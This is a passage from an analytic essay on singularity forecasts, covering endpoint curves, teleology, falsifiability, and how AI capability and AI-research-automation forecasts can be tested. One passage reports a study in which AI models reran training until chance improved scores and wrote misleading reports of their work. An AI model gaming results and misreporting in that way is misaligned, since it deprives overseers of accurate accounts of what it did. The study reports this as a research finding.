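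Teilhard de Chardin, a palaeontologist and priest, took all four steps openly. In *The Phenomenon of Man*, published in 1955 after his death, he argued that matter tends to form more complex structures and that consciousness grows with complexity. He thought human thought had already covered the Earth with a "noosphere", a layer of mind, and would eventually converge on the Omega point. Omega would be the last stage of this process, but Teilhard believed that it also already existed, outside time, and drew evolution towards itself. He identified it with Christ.

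The biographical article *Pierre Teilhard de Chardin* calls him one of the first thinkers to see energy, matter, life, culture and technology as a single cosmic evolution, the same scope as Big History today. It adds that "development" would be a more accurate word than "evolution", since there is no evidence of a population of competing universes. Teilhard often compared the universe to a growing organism. An embryo develops towards an adult form because it inherits genes that natural selection has shaped over many generations, but nobody has found anything comparable that would guide a universe towards Omega.

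Kurzweil reaches a similar conclusion from computer hardware. In *The Singularity Is Near*, he divides history into six epochs: physics and chemistry, biology, brains, technology, the merger of people with machines, and a universe that "wakes up". Fisher and Severini quote his description of this growth of order as "the ultimate story of our world". By then, he is describing what technological improvement is for as well as how it happens.

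Kurzweil (2003) takes this step in an interview, *The technology of universal intelligence*. Asked whether the expansion of intelligence is an end in itself, he replies that this is like asking about the purpose of life. He then predicts that people will saturate their region of the universe with intelligence, and adds, "I suppose you could say that's an end in itself." He thus answers a question about what matters with a forecast of what will happen. Philosophy Now's review, *The Singularity Is Near by Ray Kurzweil*, quotes him as saying that an awakened universe is "about as close to God as I can imagine". He answered "Not yet" when a documentary maker asked him whether God exists.

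### Whether the endpoint explains earlier events

We can distinguish direction from purpose by checking whether the earlier events can still be explained when the endpoint is left out. A river runs downhill because of gravity and reaches the sea as a result, so someone could explain every bend without mentioning the sea. A builder's foundations, however, make little sense without the planned house. The purpose is real, but it exists in the builder's mind before the work begins, so the future house does not cause anything.

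Korotayev's equation passes this test, even though it gives the milestone rate in 1775 in terms of the number of years left until 2029. The same hyperbola can be written as a rule for growth, in which the milestone rate increases at a speed proportional to its own square. Growth at any moment then depends only on the rate at that moment, and the endpoint follows from the starting rate and the constant of proportionality. Anyone who accepts the curve can therefore reject teleology entirely, as Korotayev does when he proposes a feedback between people and technology.

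Nazaretyan also rejects the idea that evolution has an aim. He argues that systems become more complex as a way to survive worsening conditions. In practice, though, he lets the overall pattern override explanations of particular events. Scientists have attributed the extinction of the dinosaurs to an asteroid and other mass extinctions to volcanoes or changes of climate. Nazaretyan says that the great transitions arrived "as if there were a schedule", and that the table of accelerating change refutes such explanations "for good and all". But a crater of the right age in Mexico supports the asteroid explanation, and if that evidence conflicts with a schedule derived from a list that people compiled, it is more reasonable to reject the schedule.

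Kurzweil's account of computing passes the test because engineers' efforts to improve their products explain each advance without a cosmic destiny. His claims about the universe fail it because calling the spread of order the purpose of technological change adds nothing to the explanation of microchips, and no engineers existed to have a purpose when the first atoms formed. Teilhard's Omega, if it exists, does explain earlier events, but that explanation is theological and needs theological grounds.

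Purpose can legitimately enter the final part of the story because, as Last argues, singularity theory is a narrative that helps create what it describes. A researcher who wants to build a machine more intelligent than people has a goal, and that goal explains what the researcher does. But the goal is a present intention that the researcher could abandon, and it does not explain the first mammals or the rise of cities.

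### Danto on unfinished history

The philosopher Arthur Danto raised a different objection in *Analytical Philosophy of History* (1965). He pointed out that historians constantly describe events in terms of what came later. Danto imagined an ideal chronicler who records everything at the moment it happens. Even this chronicler could not have written "The Thirty Years War began in 1618" in 1618, because whether it is true depends on what happened over the next thirty years.

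Danto concluded that people who claim to know the meaning of history as a whole treat the future as if it had already happened. An event's significance depends on its place in a longer story, and nobody knows the rest of that story yet. Life counts as a threshold because of almost four billion years of consequences. Danto's argument applies to a ninth threshold because calling a change in the 2020s or 2040s comparable to life assumes consequences that have not occurred.

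The objection does not rule out forecasts. Someone can predict how much computing power a chip will have in ten years without claiming to know its historical significance. Nor does the objection apply to the dates of past events, though it does apply to the choice of which events to include. A historian writing in 2300 might rank the internet with the Industrial Revolution or with the telegraph, and that choice would affect the last points on the curve. The objection is much stronger against Kurzweil's claim about destiny than against Korotayev's equation, but it also casts some doubt on the milestones on which the equation depends.

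### Löwith, Blumenberg and secularised salvation

The German philosopher Karl Löwith traced the idea of a meaningful direction in history to religion. In *Meaning in History* (1949), he argued that the ancient Greeks generally saw history as repeating itself, whereas Jews and Christians expected it to lead to a final fulfilment. He thought modern philosophers of progress kept this expectation but removed God, so their confidence came from a faith they no longer held. In his reading of Marx, for example, the working class has the role of a chosen people, and the classless society replaces the kingdom of God.

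Hesketh similarly says that Big History derives from the Judeo-Christian conception of history. In *The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI*, Geraci attributes to Judeo-Christian ideas about the apocalypse the belief that computers will soon become transcendently intelligent and that people will upload their minds into them. He notes that other approaches are common in Japan. Japanese engineers know the same facts about computers, so if their expectations differ, culture is probably affecting how people interpret those facts.

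Hans Blumenberg, another German philosopher, replied to Löwith in *The Legitimacy of the Modern Age* (1966). He argued that resemblance is not enough to show that one idea came from another. Christians expected God to end history from outside, whereas believers in progress extend a process already under way within it. Blumenberg also traced the idea of progress to other sources. Astronomers had learned more by combining observations over many generations, and writers had argued about whether modern literature could equal that of the ancients. Neither group needed a doctrine of salvation to conclude that knowledge could accumulate.

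Blumenberg did accept that Christianity left people in the habit of asking about the meaning of history as a whole. They went on asking after they had lost confidence in Christianity's answer, and they used the modest idea of progress to answer a question too large for it. He called this "reoccupation", because a new idea takes over the position of an old one without inheriting its content.

Blumenberg's account fits Kurzweil better than Löwith's does. Kurzweil's forecasts about computing start from the improvement of microchips, a modern observation with no religious origin. In the 2003 interview, he then uses these forecasts to answer a question about the purpose of life. They are not evidence about purpose, however good they are. Teilhard is a simpler case because he did not secularise salvation.

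### The charge of faith

Fisher and Severini list half a dozen works published between 2005 and 2024 that accuse Kurzweil of religious argument. The most precise version of the charge is in a 2012 paper by the logician Selmer Bringsjord and two co-authors. They compare the singularity with the miracles of Christianity, because both are momentous events, distant in time, that the believer has not seen. Strict deduction from premises that are certain could justify such a belief, and so could strong evidence. They find neither in the case for an intelligence explosion and conclude that its believers rely on faith, though not that it will never happen.

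Their standard is too strict for most claims about the future. One of their main arguments is that nobody can be certain machines will reach human intelligence, because human minds might be more powerful than any ordinary computer. That is true, but a forecast can be reasonable without being certain. Vinge replied that pure deduction is of little use outside mathematics, and that planners have to consider several scenarios and watch for signs of each. This is a good defense of someone who gives probabilities and says what would change them, but a weaker one of someone who announces a destiny. The charge also needs reassessing as evidence accumulates, since researchers can now test machines for abilities that people in 2012 could only imagine.

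Resembling a religious idea does not make a claim false. The Big Bang, the first threshold in Big History, is an example. Georges Lemaître, who proposed in 1931 that the universe had expanded from a "primeval atom", was a Catholic priest, and some scientists distrusted the theory because it sounded like the biblical creation. In the 1960s, astronomers detected the faint radiation that a hot early universe should have left behind, and most of the doubters accepted the theory, even though it still resembled Genesis.

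The resemblance can still be a reason to treat a story's popularity as weak evidence that it is true. People may demand less evidence for a story that offers them an escape from death and places them at the turning point of cosmic history. The same caution applies to stories of doom, which also have a long religious history, and to the comfortable belief that nothing much will change.

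## Whether the claim can be tested

If evidence could show that belief in the endpoint was mistaken, it would matter less whether people held it on faith. Eden reports that critics dismiss claims about a singularity as empirically unsound or even pseudo-scientific. These complaints differ because a failed forecast is unsound but could at least be tested, unlike a forecast that fits any outcome.

### Popper and Lakatos on testing

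Popper argued that a scientific theory must be falsifiable, meaning it must rule out something people could observe. Einstein's theory of gravity predicted that starlight would bend by a definite amount as it passed the Sun, and astronomers measuring it during a 1919 eclipse could have found a different amount. Popper contrasted this with the psychology of Alfred Adler, who explained behaviour by feelings of inferiority. Suppose one man pushes a child into the water to drown it, and another dies trying to save the child. Adler could say that the first man needed to prove he dared to commit a crime, and the second that he dared to attempt a rescue. Popper thought this flexibility was the theory's main weakness, though Adler's admirers saw it as a strength.

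But scientists don't drop a good theory at the first observation that conflicts with it. When Uranus strayed from the orbit that astronomers had calculated from Newton's laws, they supposed that an unknown planet was pulling on it, worked out where that planet must be, and found Neptune there in 1846. Mercury strayed too, and some astronomers proposed another planet, Vulcan, to explain it, but nobody ever found one.

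The philosopher Imre Lakatos proposed judging whole research programmes instead of single theories, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* (2016) calls a radical revision of Popper's criterion. PhilPapers' *Imre Lakatos* explains that a programme has a hard core of laws its members do not question and a "protective belt" of other assumptions they can revise. In a passage reproduced in *Science as Successful Prediction*, Lakatos wrote that a new theory is acceptable only if "it leads to the discovery of novel facts". A programme progresses when its revisions predict new facts and some of the predictions come true, as with Neptune. It degenerates when its members keep revising it only to fit facts they already know.

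The hard core of the convergence argument is that the gaps between milestones shrink towards zero at a definite date. Its supporters can revise the list of milestones, the date and the interpretation of the date, and they have often done so. They have also made at least one prediction of the kind Lakatos wanted. Korotayev expected Panov's list to give an equation similar to the one for Modis's list, and it did. This supports the argument, although the match could also be explained by Panov and Modis having chosen milestones in a similar way. Events since they finished their lists provide a better test.

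### Milestones due since 1995

The last milestone on Modis's list, the internet and the human genome, dates from 1995, when 34 years remained until 2029. Korotayev's equation gives the gap to the next one as

34 / 2.054 = 16.6 years

so it should have come near 2012. That leaves 17.4 years, and the same division gives a gap of 8.5 years. Repeating the calculation puts further milestones in 2020, in 2024 and in the second half of 2026. The table compares these dates with those from other versions of the argument, and with the slowdown that Modis expects.

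| Forecast | Last milestone listed | Next four milestones |
|---|---|---|
| Korotayev's equation, Modis's list | 1995 | 2012, 2020, 2024, 2026 |
| Korotayev's equation, Panov's list | 1991 | 2010, 2019, 2023, 2025 |
| Modis's exponential curve | 1995 | 2009, 2015, 2018, 2020 |
| Schmidhuber, history of computing | 1990 | 2015, 2028, 2034, 2037 |
| Schmidhuber, world history | 2000 | 2020, 2030, 2035, 2038 |
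| Modis's logistic curve | 1995 | 2033, 2078, 2146, 2270 |

The forecasts differ enough that events can distinguish between them. The logistic curve predicts no new milestones by early December 2026, while the equation for Modis's list predicts four. The equation for Panov's list predicts eight by then if its endpoint is the first day of 2027, with three of them falling between August and the end of November 2026.

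The claim is hard to test because it is unclear what counts as a milestone. Someone who wanted one for 2012 could choose the CRISPR method of editing genes, or the neural network that won that year's best-known image-recognition contest. For 2020, they could choose the first mRNA vaccines. The predicted dates are also inexact. If each gap can be off by 20 per cent, which is typical of the older ones, the first new milestone could fall anywhere between 2008 and 2015, and the ranges for the next three overlap.

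The equation fails unless the standard for a milestone changes after 1995. Modis's list has only three milestones in the twentieth century, in 1900, 1950 and 1995. A standard low enough to admit gene editing would also admit antibiotics, synthetic fertilizer, the contraceptive pill and the Moon landing, and the long gaps that produced the endpoint of 2029 would disappear. If the standard is high enough to exclude all of those, it is hard to find four milestones since 1995. A defender could combine several recent advances into one milestone, as Modis did with radio, the motor car and the aeroplane, but anyone can do that for almost any year.

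AI is the strongest single candidate, and Modis has since counted it as a milestone of 2023. That is 28 years after the previous milestone, compared with 16.6 years from the equation, 14 from the exponential curve and 38 from the logistic curve. Taken alone, a 28-year gap implies an endpoint in about 2052. A defender could accept AI as the only new milestone, move the endpoint from 2029 to the 2050s and still report a very high R², because the older milestones fit a later endpoint almost as well. By Lakatos's standard, that revision would be reasonable if it led to a new prediction that came true. The revised curve predicts the next milestone in about 2037.

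Schmidhuber's forecast from the history of computing is more informative than the others in the table. He saw that the gaps between radical changes had roughly halved each time, from the first mechanical calculator in 1623 to Charles Babbage's plans for a programmable computer in the 1830s, the founding of computer science in the 1930s and the World Wide Web in 1990. On that pattern, the next radical change should have come by 2015. In an earlier paper, *The New AI*, he was confident that the "2015 upheaval (if any)" would involve universal learning algorithms and methods similar to his Gödel machine, a program that rewrites its own code once it has proved the change useful.

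By 2015 neural networks had greatly improved speech and image recognition, and Schmidhuber had helped to invent one widely used design, LSTM. But these networks learned by adjusting numerical weights and did not prove anything about their own code. His predicted date was therefore fairly accurate, but his description matched events poorly. He had called the exercise a naive guess driven by wishful thinking, and he could have pointed to the words "if any" if nothing had happened. Even so, his description gave readers something more specific than a date to compare with events.

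His two series also show that an endpoint only loosely constrains the dates of earlier milestones. Both end in about 2040, but the next milestone after the Web falls in 2015 in one series and 2020 in the other.

### A prediction from population

Korotayev describes a regularity that leads to a sharper prediction than any he makes himself. Alexey Fomin found that world population grew by a factor of between 2.5 and 2.8 from each human revolution on Panov's list to the next, and that the gaps between revolutions shrank by about the same factor. In symbols,

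N = kαⁿ

where N is the population, n is the number of revolutions so far, α is the shared factor and k is a constant.

Much of the agreement follows from arithmetic. A population on a hyperbola grows by a factor of α whenever the time left before the endpoint shrinks by a factor of α, so any two hyperbolas with the same endpoint will match in this way. But population growth has since fallen below its hyperbola, so the two rules now disagree. About 5.4 billion people were alive in 1991, the date of Panov's last revolution. Fomin's rule puts the next revolution at a population of between 13.5 and 15 billion. The United Nations expects the population to peak at a little over 10 billion, so under that rule the next revolution would never come, whereas the fitted curve puts it in 2010.

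Korotayev regards population growth and the acceleration of history as "two closely related aspects of a single process", and he expects history to slow down. He could use Fomin's rule to test this view. One undisputed revolution at today's population of around 8 billion would be strong evidence against his view, but he would need to say in advance what would make a revolution undisputed.

### The record of endpoint dates

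Several endpoints have already passed.

| Endpoint | Who calculated it | Data | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1921, or about 2025 | Adams, 1909 | Phases of thought | Science continued past both dates |
| 1981 | Grinchenko, 2001 | Turning points in evolution and history | The date had passed 20 years before he calculated it |
| 2004 | Panov, 2003–2005 | His 20 revolutions | No burst of revolutions |
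| 2005 | Taagepera, 1976; Korotayev and colleagues, 2006 | World output | Growth stayed far below the curve |
| 13 November 2026 | Von Foerster and colleagues, 1960 | World population | Growth had been slowing since the 1960s |
| 2027 | Korotayev, 2018 | Panov's list | Pending |
| 2029 | Korotayev, 2018 | Modis's list | Pending |
| 2040 | Schmidhuber, 2006 | Milestones at halving intervals | Pending |
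| 2045 | Kurzweil, 2005 | Mainly computing power | Pending |

Few of these researchers expected anything to become infinite, so it would be unfair to count these dates simply as failed predictions of infinity. Some were not forecasts at all. Grinchenko's endpoint was already in the past, and Panov's was at most a year or so away. Rein Taagepera's date for world output is a better test because he published it 29 years ahead. Korotayev and his colleagues later got the same date from different estimates.

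As with population, people could see this pattern break long before the endpoint. Korotayev describes world output as a quadratic hyperbola:

output = C / (2005 − t)²

On this curve, the yearly growth rate is 2 divided by the number of years left. It should therefore have been about 6 per cent in 1973, 10 per cent in 1985 and 20 per cent in 1995. After 1973 the world economy grew by roughly 3 per cent a year, so anyone could have rejected the curve by the mid-1980s.

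Adams's dates were never very firm. The endpoint in *The Degradation of the Democratic Dogma* depends almost entirely on the date chosen for the end of the mechanical phase of history, so he could offer both 1921 and 2025. He also wrote that mechanical thinking may have had its greatest authority in about 1870. If the phase had ended then, his square-root rule would put the limit of thought in about 1890, well before he wrote the essay.

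Adams also wrote that if the facts disagreed with the scheme, the physicist should "assign new values to his variables" and try again. Scientists normally adjust theories to fit the facts, but Adams set no limit on how often this could happen, so no result could count against the scheme as a whole. It may be a mistake to hold him to any of this, since Shaddox notes in *Adams's Quest for the Unity of Knowledge* that some critics think he did not mean the book to be taken seriously.

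Two predictions can give the same date for different events. Korotayev points out that 2029 is also the latest date Kurzweil has proposed, but he notes in a footnote that this is when Kurzweil expects people to become immortal. Korotayev allows that this would be a sort of singularity, but a medical breakthrough is a different event from a peak in the frequency of milestones. An author can also avoid missing a date by treating the singularity as a longer period. Eden found that accounts differ on whether it is an event or a period, and that the lengths given range from a few hours to several decades.

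### Rival readings of the same endpoint

Nazaretyan reads the rising curve as a sign that a great transition is approaching, which could end in collapse, standstill or expansion into space. He sets no deadline for a collapse, because he thinks the speed of the decline would depend on events. His reading would fit a golden age in 2060, a ruined planet or a long stagnation.

He does offer one quantity that other people can measure, the "Bloodshed Ratio", which is the number of people killed in wars, political repression and everyday violence divided by the population. Between 2000 and 2010 violence killed about 500,000 people a year out of nearly 7 billion, or about 7 in every 100,000, which he considers a historical low. He had hoped that films and computer games would continue to replace real violence. Events could contradict that expectation, and he admits that they have, because the situation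 has worsened since 2011. But he never said what ratio would show that a civilization was heading for collapse.

Korotayev expects a slowdown instead, and dates its start to about 1973, when world population and output stopped following hyperbolic curves. The milestones show little sign of it. The last gap on Panov's list, from 1950 to 1991, is 41 years, and Korotayev's equation also gives 41. The last gap on Modis's list is 45 years and the equation gives 38, but the difference is within the usual error. Evidence that history began to slow in 1973 therefore has to come from other data, and Korotayev cites many studies of economic and technological growth. He gives no date by which the slowdown should also appear in the milestones.

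Modis also expects a slowdown, with his next two milestones in 2033 and 2078, but he allows for very different events on those dates. The biochemist Paul Boyer had ended his own list with two future events, the devastation of other species and the environment by human activities and the disappearance of humans. Modis suggests that these might suit his two dates. He then offers a happier pair, with a group of advances in AI, robotics and other fields in 2033, perhaps including a landing on Mars, and teleportation or the creation of life in 2078. We learn almost nothing about 2078 from this forecast, because either teleportation or human extinction would make it correct.

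*Modelling Singularities in Macroevolution* supports another reading, in which the infinity shows only that the equation has stopped describing the world. But the paper's introduction also says that a singularity can be a "harbinger of profound transformations or disruptive events", which would make the endpoint informative about the future.

So whatever happens around 2030, someone will be able to say that the curve predicted it. Popper found the same fault in Adler, but Adler explained both murder and rescue with a single theory, whereas these readings come from several people who disagree with one another. Their disagreement doesn't make the readings untestable, just as disagreement among economists doesn't make the effects of a tax cut untestable. Each reading of the endpoint could be tested on its own if its author committed to it beforehand.

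That defence works for an individual who says, for example, that there will be no milestone before 2033 and admits being wrong if one arrives. But a correct prediction doesn't support the curve itself, because everyone who predicted wrongly could have used the same curve. Modis also added AI as a milestone ten years before his curve allowed one, which shows how difficult the commitment is to keep.

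### What a scientific forecast needs

Six conditions would make a forecast of this kind testable.

1. **Other people can measure the variable.** Forecasters who choose the events themselves can, without meaning to, choose the ones that fit.
2. **The date has an error range.** Without one, nobody can tell a near miss from a failure.
3. **The author compares the curve with rivals on data that none of them has used.** Many curves fit the same past, and they differ mainly in what they imply about new observations.
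4. **The author names a mechanism and says when it stops working.** A trend lasts only as long as its causes, so a forecaster who does not know the causes cannot know how far to extend it.
5. **The author says in advance what would count as failure.** Afterwards it is too easy to find an interpretation that rescues the forecast.
6. **The endpoint explains nothing that came before it.** If earlier events happened in order to bring about the endpoint, then every event becomes evidence for it.

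The table applies these conditions to the five best-known versions.

| Condition | Adams | Von Foerster | Kurzweil | Schmidhuber | Korotayev |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measurable variable | No | Yes | Partly | No | Partly |
| Date with error range | No | Yes | Partly | Partly | Partly |
| Rivals compared on new data | No | Partly | No | No | Partly |
| Mechanism with limits | No | Partly | Partly | No | Partly |
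| Failure named in advance | No | Partly | Partly | Partly | No |
| Endpoint explains nothing earlier | Yes | Yes | No | Partly | Yes |

Adams pictured nature as an infinitely powerful dynamo that attracts human thought. He passes the last condition because the dynamo acts in the present, as gravity acts on a river, although it can sound like a future goal pulling history towards it. Kurzweil fails that condition because, as Fisher and Severini document, he calls the spread of order the "purpose" of technological change. He gets partial credit for measurability because computing power per dollar has units but the milestones do not. He also gets partial credit for naming a failure, since he has bet publicly that a machine will pass the Turing test by 2029, but losing that bet would not refute his forecast for 2045.

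Schmidhuber's error range is smaller than it looks, because he allows 10 per cent of the time between each milestone and 2040, which shrinks to nothing at 2040 itself. His endpoint also has more influence than it should. He found his milestones by counting back from it, so it determined which dates needed an event. However, he is the only one of the five who explained in detail how his own wishes might have produced the pattern.

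Von Foerster and his co-authors get partial credit for testing because they made a calculation about earlier rulers but did not try a rival curve. They also get partial credit for naming a result that would count as failure. Their equation gives a population for every year, which anyone can compare with a census, but they later defended it as a projection. Korotayev compared his curve with an exponential and tried it on a second list, but he used no events that happened after the compilers had finished. His lists did at least come from other people, who did not know how he would use them.

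Von Foerster's forecast scores best even though it failed, because the conditions measure how much people can learn from a forecast, not whether it is true. His equation was specific enough for demographers to see when it failed and look for the reason. People will learn less from Korotayev's forecast if 2029 is uneventful, since he already expects that. He could change this without new data by stating how many milestones before 2040 would show that history was still accelerating, and who should count them.

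## How forecasts about AI compare

Most current forecasts about AI start from test scores, computing budgets or the opinions of researchers. They do not mention early milestones such as the formation of the Milky Way or the first mammals. Critics suspect that these forecasts still rely on the convergence argument by assuming that technology must keep accelerating. One way to check is to remove the long history from a forecast and see whether the forecast changes.

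### Beliefs about history inside AI forecasts

Fisher and Severini argue most carefully that the old idea survives. They divide the debate between "transformationalists", who expect AI to change society profoundly, and "skeptics", and argue that the two camps disagree more about history than about technology. The camps differ on three questions: whether a non-biological intelligence is possible and recognizable, how far ahead anyone can sensibly predict, and whether technology will accelerate, advance steadily or stagnate. Fisher and Severini think science cannot prove an answer to any of these questions.

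The inherited idea of a general law of progress is clearest among technology executives. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has written of "Moore's Law for everything" and called the future it will bring "unstoppable". Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft sometimes treats exponential growth as a property of technology itself. Neither claim has much support without such a law.

More cautious writers may have inherited the idea indirectly. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom set aside the arguments of Vinge and Kurzweil and relied on surveys of experts, concluding that human-level machine intelligence would probably arrive by mid-century. But people who already take the idea seriously are more likely to answer such a survey. In the more recent survey, which Bostrom ran with a co-author, only 31 per cent responded, and about 68 per cent of the respondents came from conferences the two had run.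 They had noted the problem themselves.

That is a good reason to discount those surveys, but belief in a singularity should have made the dates too early, and researchers have also predicted dates that were too late. Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself* describes a 2023 survey of almost 3,000 AI researchers, who gave a 50 per cent chance that AI could do every job better and more cheaply than people by 2047. They thought AI might be able to download a language model and train it further by itself as soon as 2028. AI agents were already designing and running whole training experiments by 2026, so the researchers were probably too cautious about this ability.

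In *Insidious Imaginaries*, Grba (2025) goes further than Fisher and Severini and traces speculation about superintelligence to science fiction, religiosity and the interests of the AI industry. These influences may well explain why a forecast is popular, but they don't make it wrong.

Fisher and Severini also use more evidence than their thesis seems to allow. They cite falling research productivity as a reason to expect a slowdown, and they count Modis's failed internet forecast against him. Both facts bear on their third question. They quote the economist Daron Acemoglu, who wrote in 2024 that "learning from humans will not lead to better than human performance". This claim about technology has not held up. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, released in November 2026, solved two open problems in theoretical physics, as Mowshowitz reports in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026).

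Their thesis works best against people who are certain. They accept that someone could make a reasonable case for transformative AI, especially if stated as a probability, and many forecasts of that kind can be checked within months.

### A trend that new models can break

The research group Epoch AI combines scores from many AI benchmarks into one number, the Epoch Capabilities Index. It fitted a straight line to the scores of 13 record-setting "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The line starts in September 2024 and rises by 14 points a year. The analysis used no data from before 2023.

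The fit used data from 1 September 2026. It gave a score of 168 for mid-November, with a 90 per cent prediction interval of roughly 164 to 174 for the next record-setting model. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that these two models now top the index, so the record has kept rising since the fit.

This forecast could have failed in either direction within ten weeks. A record-setting model scoring below 164 in mid-November would have suggested a slowdown, and several scores above 174 would have suggested that the line was too flat. Any prediction made in September that progress was about to stop had proved wrong by November.

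Scores on the index have already departed from one earlier trend. Models without reasoning had gained about 6 points a year. Extending that trend to June 2026 gives a score of about 144, but Claude Fable 5 scored 162 that month. Popper's warning applied here, because the old trend ended when developers changed how they built the models. An earlier analysis by Epoch AI dated the change to April 2024 and found gains of about 8 points a year before it and 15 after, so the estimates depend on the data and the method.

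However, the trend has no endpoint at which the index becomes infinite. At 14 points a year, the index would reach 1,000 in the mid-2080s. A single jump to a higher steady rate doesn't create an endpoint either. Growth would have to be hyperbolic to produce one.

Even the straightness of the line depends partly on the scale. Globaia, a website that charts the index, explains that the scale is arbitrary, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet fixed at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and that earlier scores can shift by a few points when Epoch recalculates them. In Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, which introduced the method, the yearly gain was 0.6 units. Someone could also replace each score S with

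new score = 1 / (230 − S)

This change of scale keeps every model in the same order but turns the straight line into a hyperbola that reaches infinity in 2031, even though the machines would be exactly the same. An endpoint on a capability index therefore means little unless there is an independent reason for using that scale.

The index also does not show when machines will match people. Hong tested six models, including the two at the top of the index, on tasks from Epoch's own work, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. Epoch itself calls extending the trend a "naive forecast", which seems the right description.

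METR, an organization that tests AI systems, measures AI ability in more natural units. It estimates how long a skilled person would take to do tasks that an AI can complete half the time. Import AI's *Automating AI Research* (2026) gives about 30 seconds for 2022, 4 minutes for 2023, 40 minutes for 2024 and 6 hours for 2025. The yearly increases are factors of 8, 10 and 9. Under hyperbolic growth, each factor would have been clearly larger than the last, so these figures look exponential.

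This measure may be becoming less useful. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities that matter for AI research are also getting harder to measure. If nobody can devise hard enough tests, forecasts based on this measure will become harder to check just as they become more important.

### An endpoint from five AI metrics

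*The Singularity will Occur on a Tuesday*, a blog post from February 2026, uses AI data to calculate a date for the singularity in 2034, to the millisecond, and includes a countdown. Its author calls the exercise "unhinged" but explains the method clearly enough to show how such dates are calculated.

The five metrics were scores on a general-knowledge test called MMLU, the amount of text a dollar buys from a model, the time between major releases, the share of code that AI writes, and the number of research papers about "emergent" behaviour in AI. The author fitted a hyperbola to each:

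y = k / (t* − t) + c

Here t* is the endpoint, and k and c set the scale and starting level. The author chose this curve over an exponential because it reaches infinity at a finite date.

Fitting all five metrics together produced no date. The fit kept improving as the endpoint, t*, moved further into the future, because a hyperbola with a very distant endpoint is almost a straight line, and a straight line fit most of the data well. The author then looked for any metric whose R² peaked at a particular date. Only the count of papers did, so it alone determined the endpoint. Removing any other metric left the date unchanged, and correcting three wrong MMLU scores that a reader had found left it the same to the millisecond. The share of code written by AI had only two data points, which a curve with two adjustable constants will always fit perfectly.

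The author concludes that machines are improving steadily while people's excitement about them is accelerating. This is half right. The price series looks straight only because the author took its logarithm, so the straight line means exponential growth. MMLU scores cannot exceed 100 per cent, so they could never have shown a date at which growth becomes infinite.

The peak in R² is also weaker evidence than the author suggests, because steady exponential growth produces one too. The table compares a quantity that doubles every two years with a hyperbola whose endpoint is year 8.

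| Year | Doubling every two years | 24 / (8 − t) − 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 1.41 | 1.43 |
| 2 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 3 | 2.83 | 2.80 |
| 4 | 4.00 | 4.00 |
| 6 | 8.00 | 10.00 |
| 7 | 11.3 | 22.0 |
| 8 | 16.0 | no finite value |

For the first four years, the two curves never differ by more than about 1 per cent. A researcher who had data from only those years and fitted only hyperbolas would predict an endpoint four years away for a quantity that has none. The growth in the count of papers may be hyperbolic, but the post does not compare it with an exponential, so readers cannot tell from the fit whether it is. Even if it is, an endpoint in the number of papers about AI would be a fact about researchers' interests.

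### Tests of the feedback itself

An intelligence explosion requires machines to do most or all of the work of improving machines. Researchers can now test how close machines are to doing this. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) asked two models, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, to invent a better way to train AI after its initial training. Each had 3,000 hours of processor time and no internet access. Owen and Bye judged the results against a method from a recent paper by human researchers, in which a model teaches itself from its own mistakes. Neither AI had seen the paper.

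On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35 per cent of the human method's gain. This fell to 15 per cent after the researchers allowed for slower training and excluded gains that broke the spirit of the task, and what remained seems to have come from copying earlier methods. Fable 5 achieved no real improvement. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score, and Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Both also wrote misleading reports.

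Newer models that had probably seen the paper did better but still didn't fully solve the task, so both coming up with the idea and carrying it out were hard. Owen and Bye conclude that AI is far from automating AI research, though they add that progress has been exceptionally fast. Their comparison covers only one task, and it is demanding because they chose a paper that had succeeded, while many human projects produce nothing as good.

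AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* reaches a similar conclusion from two case studies. It points out that most tests of AI research use narrow tasks where success is easy to verify, and that agents do much better on these than on open questions. High scores on such tests could therefore be a poor guide to when the feedback will begin.

AI already speeds up human researchers on some tasks. In METR's pilot study *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), people had eight hours to make a training program run faster, with help from either Claude Opus 4.6 or Fable 5. The Fable 5 group needed about 4.4 hours to match what the Opus 4.6 group achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times.

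The study measured human working time on one well-defined task, and faster programming doesn't speed up chip factories or long experiments by the same amount. Fable 5 came out about four months after Opus 4.6. If every such step made all AI research 1.8 times faster, the next steps would take about 2.3 months, then 1.3, then 0.7, and infinitely many would fit into five months. The endpoint would have fallen in the second week of November 2026, the same week as von Foerster's, but nothing of the kind happened. Further experiments can at least test the assumption behind this endpoint, that the speed-up applies to the whole of AI research.

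### Forecasts given as probabilities

Evidence like this leaves plenty of room for doubt, so a careful forecaster gives a probability instead of a single date. The researchers in the 2023 survey, for example, put the chance that AI would be able to do every job by 2047 at 50 per cent.

A single event cannot refute a probability, since something with a 20 per cent chance happens one time in five. A common way to score such forecasts is to square the difference between the probability and the outcome, counting 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not:

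penalty = (probability − outcome)²

Suppose one forecaster gives a 20 per cent chance that AI will be able to do all AI research by a certain year, and another gives 80 per cent. If AI can't do this by then, the first gets a penalty of 0.04 and the second 0.64. If it can, the penalties swap. One result could be luck, but over dozens of forecasts an overconfident person scores worse than someone who gives well-judged probabilities, so short-term forecasts about benchmarks, prices and research tasks are especially useful because they build up a record long before 2040.

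When forecasters revise their probabilities, their earlier scored forecasts stay on the record and still count against them if they were wrong. This makes revising a forecast different from what Adams did when he moved his dates. The score can also be calculated without a theory of history.

### Kurzweil's dates and his law

Kurzweil makes both kinds of claim. His technical predictions often have dates and sometimes numbers. Letters from Prometheus' *Halfway to the Singularity* (2025) collects much of the record. Volunteers from the online forum LessWrong checked the predictions he made in 1999 for 2009 and 2019.

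| Prediction | Result |
|---|---|
| 172 claims for 2009 | 42% true, 46% false, 12% too vague |
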